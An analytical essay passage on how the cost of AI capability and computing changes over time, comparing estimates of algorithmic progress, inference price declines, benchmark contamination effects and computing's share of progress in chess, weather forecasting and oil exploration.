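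Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates of its training computation have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the computation for recent models more than for older ones, the true gain from algorithms is larger than sixfold.

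| Source | What gets cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model to reach a given score | 5–10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, due to algorithms only | About 3 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 |
| Zhu | Tokens from a model of given quality | 2.1 |
| Zhu | Tokens from the same model | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | Computation to train a given capability | About 6 |

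Multiplying these factors together would count some improvements twice. A better training method might let a developer build a model half the size with the same ability. That model costs less to train and less to run, so the improvement appears in both kinds of estimate. If the method only shortens training and leaves the model the same size, the computation for each answer costs as much as before.

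### Scores that overstate progress

Developers can train models for particular tests, or accidentally train them on the answers, so a cheap model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Zhu tested the effect of this by removing benchmarks with signs of such contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the measured price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds as much as the whole quality-adjusted fall. Benchmarks that rank models reliably can therefore still be a poor measure of how fast prices fall.

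Real work also involves costs that benchmarks don't include. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article mentioned retries, extra software to check the results, and the person who approves them. Suppose a task needs $1 of AI and $1 of human checking. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper and the checking stays the same, the total falls only from $2 to $1.08.

### The best models use more computation

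Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that harder problems will keep AI expensive. A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it must pay for the computation behind every answer. If models solve harder problems by computing for longer, each answer costs more. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his argument and Epoch AI's reply, which accepts the logic but disputes that the cost will stay high. By Epoch AI's figures, the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

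Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose by 3 to 18 times a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. About half of the progress on science questions coincided with higher spending per test, and scores on those questions had levelled off for models below a fixed price. But in mathematics and software repair, cheap models improved almost as fast as expensive ones. A 10-cent model matched a $1 model's mathematics score after about three months.

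Whether computing gets cheaper for an AI user therefore depends on whether the user's needs stay the same. If a task costs $10 on today's best model and the price of that capability falls fivefold a year, the task will cost 8 cents in three years. Someone who always needs the best model, and whose costs rise threefold a year from the same $10, will be paying $270 by then.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the leading models. Anyone who can wait a year may be able to avoid most of the cost that worries Ord, but a company whose rivals use the best model may not be able to wait.

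### Gains that need large models and a lot of computing

Some improvements help only at large scale. Among open models, mixture-of-experts models are the cheapest way to reach higher scores, but ordinary models are still cheaper for the lowest ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert has to be a certain size to be useful, and that sending each token to the right expert adds overhead. This may partly explain why the price of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. People who run small models for simple work should therefore expect much slower price declines.

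Finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas but need better hardware to test them. If that is right, a hardware slowdown would slow algorithms too, and software could not compensate for long. Sherry and Thompson's data don't fit this very well, since progress in exact algorithms slowed after the 1970s, while hardware was still improving quickly.

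The idea fits AI better, because researchers can rarely tell whether a training method works without training a model. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. More expensive chips would therefore raise the cost of finding better methods, though these methods would offset some of the increase by making each experiment cheaper.

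### Where progress depends on more computing

For many other uses, computing power seems to matter more than algorithms. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five such uses in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* and found that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. In each case, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

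| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo rating scale |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day temperature forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of successful wells up by 43 percentage points |

A company might need more computing each year just to maintain its results. As BP used up the easier oil sites, for example, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if it had used the same amount of computing. To keep the rate steady, it needed about 2.1 times as much computing each year as the year before, so its computing bill would have grown unless computing got 53% cheaper a year.

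These results probably overstate computing's contribution. Computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 242 points, computing would account for 34 of those 37.6 points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected only 200 points from a tenfold increase, which would reduce computing's contribution to 28 points a year.

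A more direct test suggests that software plays a larger role. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Much better software can replace a great deal of hardware, even in computer chess, where computing power seems to explain 88% of the progress.

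Slow hardware progress is still a serious problem for a forecaster with a fixed budget. If the price-performance of suitable chips grows by 49% a year, the forecaster can afford ten times as much computing, and the next third of a degree, in about six years. This takes 15 years on CPUs whose cost falls by 14% a year, and more than 70 at the 3% annual fall in Coyle and Hampton's main results. If the forecaster's algorithms also improved by 28% a year, the median rate for problems with a billion items, the wait with CPU costs falling by 14% a year would again be about six years. But about half of all algorithm families have barely improved, and a program that depends on one of them would still take 15 years to reach the same gain.
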